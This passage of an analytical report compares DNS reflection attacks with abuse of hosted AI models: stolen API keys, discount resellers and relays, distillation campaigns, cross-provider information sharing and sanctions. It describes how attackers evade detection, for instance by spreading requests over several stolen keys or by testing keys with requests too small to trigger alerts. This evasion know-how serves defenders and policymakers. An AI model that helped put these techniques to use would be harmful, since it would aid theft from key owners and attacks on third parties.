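Even if an attacker could redirect those answers to a victim, the victim would receive less than 2% of the traffic the attacker sent. The ratio depends on the kind of work. A one-line request for a long essay produces far more text than it contains, but the essay goes back to the sender, so it can't flood anyone else's connection.

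For money, the equivalent of the amplification factor is the official price divided by what the abuser pays. A discount of *d* multiplies a customer's money by

1 ÷ (1 − *d*)

A dollar buys about seven dollars' worth of usage at the 86% discount that Qian considers typical of resellers, and about 45 dollars' worth at the 97.8% discount that Lenhard found at the cheapest reseller. These are upper limits, because some relays substitute a cheaper model or bill for extra tokens. A thief with a stolen key pays nothing for usage, so the main limits are the account's spending cap and the time before someone cancels the key.

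The factor of 45 works differently from the factor of 40 in DNS. A resolver sends out 40 times as many bytes as it receives. A reseller's discount doesn't make the model cheaper to run, so when a customer pays 14 cents for a dollar of usage, either someone else pays the other 86 cents or the provider never receives it.

Skill is harder to measure. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report describes a French-speaking activist who used Claude to attack European political parties, media organizations and think tanks. This one person targeted 42 organizations and got into the internal systems of at least 14. Anthropic says that a year earlier, such a campaign would have required many skilled operators. AI reduces the skill and labor an attack takes but leaves the possible gain largely unchanged, so attackers can now gain from targets that were once not worth the effort.

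Researchers have no accepted number for this gain. To calculate one, they would need to know what the same attacker could have done without the model. Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable, and says they aren't typical. It also found that the attackers relied on familiar weaknesses, such as stolen passwords and outdated equipment, and that in several of the most serious cases a person directed every step.

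The gain in skill also comes from the model, not the relay, since a customer who pays full price gets the same help. The relay can lower the price and hide who is asking.

### Who pays when forged packets leave a network

Suppose a computer sends 10 Mbit/s of forged queries to a resolver, and the answers are 40 times as large. The computer's network carries 10 Mbit/s out, which its operator may never notice. The resolver sends 400 Mbit/s to the victim. The operator of the computer's network could have stopped the attack most easily, but the attack burdens that operator least.

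According to Luckie, Beverly and colleagues (2019) in *Network Hygiene, Incentives, and Regulation*, the fundamental obstacle to source-address validation is that operators pay for filtering that benefits other people's networks. *Source Address Validation* (2023) describes the problem as a negative externality, meaning that one party's decision harms others. Filtering outgoing packets doesn't protect an operator from the same kind of attack because, as CAIDA's *Spoofer* page points out, the operator can still receive forged packets from elsewhere.

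CAIDA, a research group at the University of California, San Diego, asks volunteers to run a program that tries to send forged packets from their own networks. CAIDA's *State of IP Spoofing* summarizes the past year's tests. The clearest results exclude computers behind home routers and similar devices, which often rewrite source addresses. That leaves 777 networks that volunteers tested over IPv4, the older version of internet addressing. Forged packets got out of every tested part of 143 networks, at least half the tested parts of 29, and a smaller share of another 30:

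(143 + 29 + 30) ÷ 777 ≈ 26%

For IPv6, the newer version, the share was 29%.

The IPv4 figure has hardly changed in 13 years. A 2013 Internet Society article based on the same project estimated that about 25% of networks allowed spoofing, and Luckie and colleagues found that at least a quarter did in the year to August 2019. Different volunteers took part at different times, so small changes mean little, but a large improvement would probably have shown up.

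These figures are far lower than in Wang and colleagues' test of networks with misconfigured devices, where 84.2% had no outbound filtering. Neither sample is random. CAIDA relies on volunteers who install a security test, and their networks may be better run than average. CAIDA's 777 networks are also only about 1% of the roughly 65,000 on the internet in 2019.

*Martians Among Us* (2025) cites a third kind of evidence: at a large European exchange where networks pass traffic to one another, 72% of the member networks sent packets with source addresses that should never appear on the public internet. This suggests careless filtering is common. But such packets often escape by accident, and a network can leak a few without letting its users forge any address they like.

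Filtering also varies by country. Between May 2016 and August 2019, volunteers found that 55% of the Brazilian networks they tested allowed spoofing, compared with 31.5% of all networks tested. Brazil later had more transparent forwarders than any other country.

Even if only 26% of networks allow spoofing, attackers have plenty to choose from, and according to the Internet Society article, they don't need many. Filtering on three-quarters of networks may therefore prevent far fewer than three-quarters of attacks.

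Incentives don't fully explain the lack of filtering, because operators who would benefit from it may still not get around to it. Luckie and colleagues found that inbound filtering, which protects an operator's own network, is less common than outbound filtering, even though self-interest would favor the inbound kind. At least two-thirds of the networks they tested accepted packets from outside with forged internal source addresses. They also cite a survey of 84 operators in which a lack of knowledge and time made it hard to keep filters accurate.

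Reminders probably made little difference either. Between February 2016 and December 2018, Luckie and colleagues sent 1,877 private emails to networks that had failed the test, but networks fixed the problem no more slowly after the emails stopped. Operators who had joined an industry program and publicly promised to filter were no more likely than others to do so. The researchers concluded that the remaining networks would probably start filtering only if equipment manufacturers turned it on by default.

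The measurements have a similar problem because many people benefit from them without paying. CAIDA says its funding for the project has lapsed and that it relies on donations to continue.

### Who pays for each kind of AI access

An AI provider charges most requests to some account, so misuse leaves a financial record that a forged DNS packet doesn't. Who bears the cost depends on how the abuser got access:

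| Source of access | Who bears the cost | What they might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen key | The key's owner | A sudden rise in charges |
| Support chatbot that answers anything | The company that runs it | Higher charges and conversations unrelated to its business |
| Free trial credit | The provider | Many new accounts that use up their credit and leave |
| Stolen card or disputed payment | Usually the provider | A payment dispute, after it has run the model |
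| Shared flat-rate subscription | The provider, and perhaps its other subscribers | An account that constantly uses its full allowance |

The owner of a stolen key pays for the thief's requests, according to The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026). If the provider cancels some of the charges, it bears the cost of that computing. Victims may therefore end up paying less than the sums in news reports, which are the amounts billed.

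Free credit may likewise cost a provider less than its face value. If an abuser uses up $100 of credit, the provider loses computing time that normally costs it less than $100, unless it has to turn away a paying customer. If the abuser uses a stolen card, the provider appears to have a paying customer until the cardholder disputes the charge and the bank takes the money back. The provider can't recover the computing time.

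Sharing a flat-rate subscription exploits how providers set prices. A provider can offer a generous allowance because most subscribers don't use all of it, much as a gym sells more memberships than it has room for. Suppose a plan costs $100 a month and a typical subscriber uses $50 of computing. If a pool operator shares one plan among enough customers to use $300 of computing, the provider loses $200 and needs the profit from four typical subscribers to cover it. If the provider responds with tighter limits or higher prices, honest subscribers bear part of the loss.

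The pool operator has paid for the plan, so there may be no stolen card or unexpected bill to reveal the problem. The NSA, CISA and FBI therefore advise providers to compare each subscriber's usage with what the subscription should support, and to look for new accounts that immediately use as much as they can.

People who buy cheap access can become victims too. Anthropic describes a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that advertised discounted access to Claude but secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model. The group's software also stole customers' Anthropic credentials, which the group sold to other resellers.

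### Bills of up to a million dollars

The November 2026 report by Google Threat Intelligence Group and Mandiant is the best evidence of what stolen access costs. It reports totals of up to $1 million and fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day.

Markovic (2026), in *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills*, describes one attacker who supplied a resale service with stolen keys. The attacker made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in less than eight hours and left the victim with nearly $1 million in charges. The average rate was at least

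500,000 ÷ (8 × 60) ≈ 1,042 calls a minute

For comparison, Anthropic's lowest standard limit for Claude Fable 5.2 is 4,000 requests a minute. A request limit of that size wouldn't have stopped this thief, although a separate limit on tokens might have. A spending cap of $200,000 a month, Anthropic's highest standard cap, would have prevented about four-fifths of the charges.

*Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports the calls and the near-million-dollar bill separately, so the whole bill may not have come from those eight hours. If the calls did account for all of it, each cost almost $2, which suggests long requests, long answers or both.

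Security researchers had expected bills of this size. In May, GBHackers (2024) reported that an undetected attack could cost a victim more than $46,000 a day. Later that year, CyberInsider cited Sysdig research in reporting that attacks using the most advanced models could cost over $100,000 a day. Mandiant has now found charges above that level in real incidents.

Google contrasts the theft of access to hosted models with cryptojacking, where the cost builds up gradually. A thief who uses a hosted model can run up a large bill within hours, because the provider supplies the machines and charges for each request.

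Sugue reports that in several of the incidents, the attackers turned on AI services that the victim had never used in its cloud account. A company can therefore get a large AI bill even if it doesn't use AI, and may have nobody watching for one. But any AI use at such a company is suspicious, and Google advises organizations to treat it as a critical security incident when someone turns on these services without permission.

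Mandiant's cases are probably worse than the average theft. Companies tend to call in outside investigators after serious break-ins, so the firm's records would leave out many small thefts that a customer noticed and stopped quickly.

### Three weeks on a stolen key

A stolen key can also harm people with no connection to its owner. Anthropic's September report describes suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for stealing data and threatening to publish it unless the victims pay. They stole Anthropic customers' AI keys during several break-ins. An attacker then used one key for roughly three weeks to attack other organizations, breaking into a French retail chain and probing an online identity service. The group also continued its attack on a nonprofit it had already broken into.

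The retail chain could not cancel a key that belonged to someone else, and had no reason to know that the key existed. Similarly, the victim of a reflection attack can't install a filter on the network that lets the forged packets out. In both cases, someone other than the main victim is best placed to stop the attack.

Stolen keys also hide the attacker. Anthropic says that people who steal AI credentials gain cover, because their requests appear to come from the credentials' owner, as well as something to sell and computing at someone else's expense. In a reflection attack, the attacker poses as the victim, but in the ShinyHunters case the attacker posed as the key's owner and harmed other organizations.

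The owner of the keys and the target can also be the same company. Another group stole production keys from an AI vendor's testing system, automatically switched to them from its own, and used them to continue attacking both the vendor and unrelated organizations.

John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, told Sugue that securing AI resources would protect companies from runaway costs and everyone else from "a deluge of cheap, autonomous attacks".

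### Whether bills make owners act faster

The owner of a stolen key gets a bill, while the owner of a DNS forwarder may never notice that attackers use it, so key owners are likely to act much faster. There is some evidence that they do. The resale service in Markovic's account announced several outages, probably because victims had discovered the thefts and revoked their keys. At $100,000 a day, a bill reaches $1 million in ten days, whereas Luckie and colleagues found that 21% of the unfixed address blocks in their data had remained unfixed for more than six months.

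But some stolen keys are used for much longer than a few days. The ShinyHunters affiliate used one key for about three weeks, and the French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. The activist divided the requests among several keys, which helped the requests blend in with the owners' normal traffic.

A bill is a useful warning only if the theft makes it noticeably larger. Suppose a company spends $3,000 a day on AI and a thief adds $100 a day. After three weeks, the thief has cost the company $2,100, but its spending has risen by only about 3%, which could easily pass for a busy period. Someone who resells stolen access has a reason to use as much of it as possible, while someone planning break-ins may need much less. The thefts that do the most harm to third parties may therefore be hard to find from the bill alone.

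Attackers also pay attention to what their victims can see. According to Markovic, one group tested stolen keys with requests too small to trigger security alerts. Sugue reports that another attacker monitored the victim's billing page to measure the costs. In a report quoted by Muncaster, Google predicts that this trade will continue, with thieves "passing the billing costs to victims before compromises are detected".

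Even a large bill has to reach someone who recognizes it as a sign of theft. In *LLMjacking*, Morin (2026) argues that security staff as well as finance staff should review unexpected AI costs. Earlier research on warnings supports her concern. Luckie and colleagues cite a study in which researchers notified the owners of 44,000 vulnerable websites. Although the owners' own security was at stake, the warnings led to only a marginal improvement, partly because they often didn't reach the right person.

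An account owner who promptly replaces stolen credentials may still not end the theft. Anthropic found that attackers created new credentials inside victims' accounts so that they could get back in later. If the attackers had planted software on a victim's computer, it could steal the replacements too.

The evidence suggests that bills lead owners to stop large thefts faster than most network operators fix spoofing, but are much less reliable for small thefts. The comparison is uneven because CAIDA's volunteers repeatedly tested thousands of networks, whereas the AI cases come from a few investigations, which can't include thefts that nobody discovered.

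The argument also applies only to owners who pay for what they use, which excludes resellers. When an attacker uses free credit or disputes the payment, the provider bears the loss and can close the account, so it has a reason and the means to act. When a key is stolen, the provider can limit the damage even before the owner notices. Google's recommendations include spending caps, separate quotas for each model, and restrictions on what each key can do.

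### Attacks on a victim's budget

Some abusers may send requests only to run up a victim's bill, use up its quota or occupy capacity that other customers need. This is the closest AI equivalent to a reflection attack, because the content of the answers doesn't matter. Theft for resale can have the same effect without any intent to disrupt. In one of Mandiant's cases, a resale business used up a company's quotas to serve its own customers. A spending cap limits the bill, but once the abuser's requests reach it, the victim's real users lose the service too. Separate caps for each application or user can keep one abuser from exhausting the whole allowance, if the company can tell its users apart.

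## Whether concentration helps attackers or defenders

Google and Cloudflare run the resolvers behind about three-quarters of transparent forwarders, and a few American companies make the AI models that distillers most want to copy. These companies could stop a lot of abuse by changing their own systems, but their size also helps attract abusers. Which effect is stronger depends largely on what attackers could use instead.

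### How much abuse goes through the largest services

The figure for forwarders describes where attackers could send their queries, which may differ from where they do send them. Yazdani, Resing and Sperotto's *Glossy Mirrors* examines 555,881 DNS reflection attacks from 2023, using data from a security company whose equipment monitors more than 500 networks in 95 countries. Large public resolvers appeared in far more attacks than other devices, but the most frequently used one appeared in only 10.5% of them, or about 58,000. Of all the reflecting devices, 99% each appeared in fewer than 0.04% of attacks, or about 220.

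The data record the machine that sent the answer to the victim, so a query that reached Google through a transparent forwarder counts as an attack through Google. This suggests that most attackers in 2023 weren't using the method Koch and colleagues tested a year later. However, the researchers counted attacks rather than traffic, and a large resolver may have supplied much of the traffic in the attacks where it did appear.

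Attackers had many more open resolvers to choose from than they used. Scans at the end of 2023 found about 1.6 million, but the vast majority of attacks used fewer than 200 reflecting devices, and even the attacks that used the most involved only about 94,000.

Distillers have far less choice. The NSA, CISA and FBI list the models they believe six Chinese companies copied. By their account, DeepSeek and Moonshot each used models from the Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok families, and the other four each used models from at least two of those families. Claude is the only family listed for all six.

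A distiller who loses access to the leading American models has few replacements, whereas an attacker who can't use Google's resolver has a million others to try, many of which will work.

### What attackers gain from a large service

A small resolver may slow down or fail when an attacker uses it, and its owner may notice. Koch and colleagues point out that the large anycast resolvers scale easily as requests increase, so their ordinary users may not notice an attack.

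Distillation can also be small compared with a provider's normal traffic. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI estimated that the 16 million exchanges Anthropic reported in February contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, according to CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank. OpenAI's programming interface handles more than 15 billion tokens a minute, so it could process that amount in

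150 ÷ 15 = 10 minutes, or 400 ÷ 15 ≈ 27 minutes

The campaigns are unlikely to have put much strain on Anthropic's service. Anthropic may handle less traffic than OpenAI, but the campaigns were spread over much more than half an hour.

The same tokens are very useful to a distiller. CNAS compares them with the examples DeepSeek used to fine-tune its R1 model, an estimated 6.4 billion tokens according to the research group Epoch AI. If the three companies had divided Lambert's total equally, each would have received 8 to 21 times that amount. Even eight times is a lot of training data, though CNAS overstates the difference when it says "orders of magnitude" more.

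Large services are also hard to block. The victim of an attack through Google's resolver, 8.8.8.8, could drop all traffic from that address, but anyone on its network who relies on the resolver could then no longer look up names. AI providers have a similar problem with relays. CNAS reports that relays send requests through cloud companies and home internet connections that also carry legitimate traffic, and that operators replace blocked servers faster than anyone can update blocklists.

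A crude block can cut off many legitimate users. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) recounts that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't sort users by nationality in real time, so it shut the models down for everyone. The government lifted the order nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards. The order was about nationality rather than relays, but a provider that can't tell a reseller's customers from its own would face the same choice.

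Popularity also creates a market for relays. Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, points out that ordinary customers help pay for the relays. Distillers can then use them without building their own.

### The most powerful fifth of open resolvers

The best-known evidence that defenders can benefit from concentration comes from the University of Twente in the Netherlands. Ramin Yazdani, then a doctoral student there, describes the work in APNIC's *Open DNS resolvers, from bad to worse* (2022). His team scanned the internet for open resolvers and sent them several kinds of query for a name it controlled. The team also ran the name's authoritative server, so it could choose the size of the answers.

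The answer to a simple address lookup was about twice the size of the query, while the largest test answer was more than 150 times the size. Many resolvers couldn't deliver large answers, and most didn't support the signed records that make answers long. The top 20% of resolvers, ranked by the highest amplification factor each one supported, accounted for about 80% of the combined power of all the resolvers.

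If the average resolver has a power of 1, the average in the top fifth is

80% ÷ 20% = 4

and the average among the rest is

20% ÷ 80% = 0.25

The top fifth is therefore 16 times as powerful, on average, as the others. If network operators fixed those devices, an attacker who picked at random from the rest would get a quarter of the previous amplification.

Attackers don't have to pick resolvers at random, though. Removing a fifth of the 1.6 million found in late 2023 would leave about 1.3 million, and most attacks need fewer than 200. An attacker could look for the strongest that remained. The combined power of all open resolvers might fall by 80%, but no attack uses all of them, so actual attacks could shrink by much less. In later slides for DNS-OARC, an association of DNS operators and researchers, Yazdani gives the reduction as "up to 80%".

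The ranking also leaves out the speed of each resolver's connection. A device that multiplies traffic by 100 over a slow household line may do less damage than one that multiplies it by 40 from a data center. According to Yazdani's slides, a considerable share of reflecting devices are in data centers and clouds, where connections are usually fast. A ranking that combined amplification and connection speed might give operators a better list of devices to fix first. The team kept its own list private because it would have been just as useful to attackers, and offered to work with operators.

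AI relays are less concentrated, at least by host. Markovic reports that no hosting company had more than about 11% of them in Team Cymru's first count. CNAS scanned for two other widely used relay programs and found a disproportionate number of servers in Hong Kong and Singapore. That gives two governments some influence over the trade, but an operator can rent a server in another country. The companies that run the models are much harder to replace, so the best equivalent of removing the top fifth may be for those companies to act together.

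### Why no company sees a whole campaign

Google runs every site that answers queries to 8.8.8.8, so it could add up their counts without anyone's permission. An AI developer often can't do the same, even for its own model, because cloud companies also sell access to it. When a customer uses Claude through Amazon's cloud, for example, the request goes to Amazon, and Anthropic may see little or nothing of it.

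CNAS divides the evidence of distillation into four types: what the customer asks for, who the customer appears to be, where on the network the requests come from, and how the customer behaves over time. The companies involved differ in how much of this evidence they can see and how much they want to stop distillation.

| Company | What it can see | Its reason to stop distillation |
|---|---|---|
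| Model developer | Nearly everything about requests sent to its own service | Strong, because distillation helps its competitors |
| Cloud company | Nearly everything about requests sent to its cloud | Weaker, because it earns money from many developers' models |
| Routing service | Which customer sent each request and which provider received it | Weak, because it earns more when it handles more requests |
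| Gray-market reseller | Often the prompt, the customer's identity and the network address | None, because customers pay it to hide them |

Routing services are legitimate businesses that let an app reach many companies' models through one connection, so the app company can easily switch when one model is expensive or out of service. But a routing service may present its own credentials to the provider instead of the customer's, and it can divide one customer's requests among several providers. The routing service knows which requests belong together but has no obligation to tell the providers.

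The cloud companies also have mixed incentives. They have close business ties with American developers, but they also offer models from DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot, three of the companies accused of distillation. CNAS adds that it can be unclear whether the developer or the cloud company is responsible for stopping a campaign.

Privacy promises further divide the evidence of misuse between hosts and model developers. Amazon guarantees that "users' inputs and model outputs are not shared with any model providers". A hospital or law firm may choose Amazon for that reason, and could fairly object if Amazon made an exception whenever a developer became suspicious. But the promise also keeps developers from seeing distillers' inputs and outputs, at least until Amazon itself identifies the distillers.

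A relay can hide almost everything about a customer except the prompt, which the model has to process to answer, so the company running the model always has some evidence. But many distillation prompts look harmless individually and are suspicious only because they are repeated. If a distiller divides 30,000 variations of a prompt equally among a developer and two clouds, each company sees only 10,000 of them, mixed in with its other customers' requests.

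### What the companies share

Some of the largest developers have started to combine their evidence. An article from Fudan University in Shanghai cites a Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing information by early April 2026, despite tensions between the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. They share it through the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit industry body they helped found.

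Anthropic says it shared intelligence, where appropriate, with authorities and industry partners about the cases in its September report, which covers hacking, fraud, surveillance and influence campaigns as well as distillation.

The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that companies, including cloud companies and routing services, compare activity across providers to catch campaigns spread over several of them. Including routing services could make a particularly large difference, because they know which requests split across providers came from the same customer.

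CNAS has a more specific proposal, a shared database of hashes, which are short codes calculated from text. If two companies calculate the same hash, they know they received the same prompt without either showing the other the text. CNAS takes the idea from the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, whose members exchange hashes of terrorist material so that each can remove copies quickly.

Hash matching is better suited to terrorist videos than to distillation prompts. People usually pass around copies of the same video, while the distillers that Anthropic described sent thousands of variations of a prompt. Changing one word of a prompt completely changes an ordinary hash. CNAS refers to "similar or matching" hashes, so it may mean a type that gives similar texts similar hashes. Such hashes would catch more variations but also produce more false matches, for example between unrelated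 companies that use the same popular template.

American antitrust law is another obstacle. It limits cooperation between competitors, and companies worry that sharing information about customers might break it. In 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission reassured companies about sharing information on cyberattacks, because this information was technical and limited and didn't involve competitive matters such as prices. CNAS wants the two agencies to issue similar guidance on distillation.

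The Stored Communications Act is harder to deal with. It restricts what providers may disclose about their customers' messages and records. One exception allows disclosures that protect the provider's own rights or property, but it's unsettled whether that covers sharing through an industry-wide database. CNAS concedes that the agencies can explain the existing exceptions but not expand them.

Any such system also depends on who joins. In June 2026, CNAS noted that xAI, which developed Grok, was not a member of the Frontier Model Forum. Since Grok is on the agencies' lists for DeepSeek and Moonshot, the other developers were missing information about at least two companies they were trying to stop.

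When providers share information, each one still decides whom to ban. If all the leading providers banned the same customers, a distiller could no longer move from one to the next. But a mistaken ban would also do much more harm. A company that Anthropic bans by mistake can usually switch to OpenAI or Google, whereas a joint ban would cut it off from all the best models. An agreement among competitors to refuse the same customers would probably also be harder to defend under antitrust law than an exchange of technical data.

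When a provider suspects distillation, it can also act without partners by subtly altering the model's answers to make them less useful for training. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend this measure, but their advisory warns that distillers have sophisticated ways to check the quality of answers and detect such defenses.

Honest customers are less likely to have such checks, so the measure could hurt them more than the distillers. A DNS server that detects a possible attack can send a truncated reply, which a genuine client will respond to by retrying over TCP. But a customer who receives a slightly worse answer from a model has no sign that anything is wrong and no way to request the proper one. If the answer is software or a calculation, the error might go unnoticed for months.

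### Measures against resellers

Providers can close a reseller's accounts, but they can't fine its owner or freeze its bank account. In November 2026, Feldman and two coauthors argued in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, that the US government has the tools to act against resellers. CNAS describes several measures the government could use.

The Commerce Department could add resellers to its Entity List, which restricts exports to the foreign organizations on it. But the department doesn't currently treat access to a hosted model as an export it controls, so an American provider might still be allowed to serve a listed reseller, although the provider would have to screen its customers more carefully.

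A presidential order under emergency economic powers could go further by forbidding American companies to provide AI services to particular resellers or developers. The government could also freeze those organizations' assets. CNAS recommends starting with the resellers involved in documented campaigns and extending the full sanctions to the Chinese developers only if they don't stop. It also wants the Treasury to warn banks about payments to resellers and the Justice Department to seek help from countries where resellers operate. An article in Just Security, another legal publication, proposes a similar series of steps.

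Legal action against resellers has to cross many borders. In December 2024, Microsoft sued the operators of a service that resold stolen access to AI models on its cloud. The named defendants were in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Iran and the United Kingdom. CNAS cites the case to illustrate the limits of enforcement, since resellers can reopen under new names and often operate where authorities are less likely to act.

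The Atlantic Council, another think tank, raises a related objection from its research into spyware companies, arguing that restrictions on named companies and countries will always lag behind a market in which companies keep restructuring. It still supports export controls, but wants rules that apply to the whole market, including subsidiaries and resellers. CNAS offers a partial solution, in which providers would look more closely at any new intermediary that shares servers, staff or payment channels with one already on the list.

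Uren is more pessimistic and expects resellers to adapt to anything short of a total ban because the trade is profitable. They already forge identity documents, and when forgeries fail, their agents travel to low-income countries and recruit real people to pass the checks in person. He thinks an extreme measure like the June shutdown would probably have stopped Chinese distillation, but only because it stopped nearly everyone from using the models.

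This is a very high standard for success, since a measure could shrink the market considerably without closing it. Sending an agent abroad to recruit people costs more than forging a document, and the reseller has to pass that cost on to its customers. If prices rise far enough, customers who can buy directly from the provider will do so. Those who can't, including most customers in China, may buy less or switch to a Chinese model.

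Pressuring the distillers themselves might work better. In a June letter to American lawmakers, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of using more than 25,000 fraudulent accounts to generate 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5, an average of fewer than 26 per account per day. Unlike a reseller, Alibaba can't close and reopen under another name. Anthropic pointed out that the company is also listed on the New York Stock Exchange and does business in the United States.

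Uren agrees that this approach is more promising, but in early July he doubted that the government would risk its relationship with China. He cites a mid-June Reuters report that more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, were due to be added to the Entity List. The government didn't follow through, because it wanted to avoid raising tensions. But by late July, he wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (2026) that the government "seems certain" to add some Chinese technology companies to the list.

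In November, the government tightened the rules on a different kind of intermediary, companies that rent out advanced American chips. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports that overseas data centers with customers in China, Russia, Iran or Cuba must now identify their end users. The rule doesn't cover relays to hosted models, but it requires information that AI providers can't get from resellers. The House of Representatives has also passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, and CNAS believes the bill would let the Commerce Department regulate hosted models as well.

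By late November, The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* described pressure on Chinese developers from both the government and American AI companies. This suggests Uren's July forecast was too gloomy, though it doesn't show that resellers were losing business.

### Where abusers would go next

If Google and Cloudflare made transparent forwarders useless for attacks, most attackers might be barely affected. The 2023 data suggest that they mainly used other resolvers. The change would matter more for the future, because it would remove a way attackers could make attacks much larger than they are now.

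Attackers can also use methods that don't involve DNS. The security company that supplied Yazdani and colleagues' data counted more than 13.1 million denial-of-service attacks in 2023, and the 555,881 DNS reflection attacks in their study are about 4% of that total. The true share that used DNS reflection was higher, because the researchers excluded attacks that combined it with other methods.

One alternative is to flood the victim directly from a botnet, a network of hijacked machines. This doesn't require forged addresses or open resolvers, but without amplification, the machines would have to send 40 times as much traffic to match a reflection attack with an amplification factor of 40. If they use their real addresses, the victim's internet provider can block them and alert their owners. Better-protected resolvers would therefore leave attackers with a method that requires more traffic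 and is easier to trace.

An abuser's most obvious alternative to a hosted AI model is an open-weight model, which anyone can run because its developer has published the trained model. Whether it is good enough depends on what the abuser wants to do.

Many people who buy from resellers only want cheap help with their code, and an open-weight model may serve them well. According to War on the Rocks, a publication on defense and foreign policy, Nvidia's Jensen Huang said that American companies should "absolutely" use Chinese models that are cheaper than American ones. If resellers' customers switched to such models, providers would benefit because the relays would lose much of their income and distillers would have fewer ordinary requests to hide among.

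A criminal hacker who switches to an open-weight model is a bigger problem. No provider can read the prompts or close the account if the model runs on the hacker's own machine. Large models need powerful chips, which many hackers would have to rent, so a cloud company might still be able to cut them off. But it would have less evidence of misuse than a provider that examines every prompt.

Hackers may not need the best model. In Anthropic's September report, all but one of the cases involved only the company's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The exception was a distillation campaign, and none of the hackers used the more capable Fable or Mythos models. Anthropic says safeguards on those two greatly reduce their ability to carry out harmful cyber tasks. The hackers may also have found the other models good enough, in which case an open-weight model some months behind the leaders could be too.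 The report covers only misuse of Claude, so it can't show how many hackers have already switched to other models.

Distillers are in a different position because they want to learn from a model better than their own. But CNAS notes that once one Chinese developer has absorbed an American model's abilities, others can distill from that developer's model instead. Dagher (2026), in *America Must Protect Its Training Data*, writes that American companies also sell training data to Chinese AI developers, and no change to a hosted model would stop those sales. He describes Moonshot's Kimi K3 as within reach of the leading American models.

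However, a developer trying to catch up with the leaders gains less from distilling a model that is also behind. Distillers therefore have the strongest reason to keep using models from the few leading companies, so those companies have more power over them than over hackers or people looking for cheap code.

That power weakens each time someone publishes a successful copy. In February, Anthropic warned that distilled models were unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, and that publishing them would spread dangerous abilities beyond any one government's control. By July, both the American and Chinese governments had signaled plans to rein in open-weight models, according to Uren, and Beijing was considering limits on exporting them. Such limits could delay or prevent new releases, but people who have already downloaded a model can keep using it.
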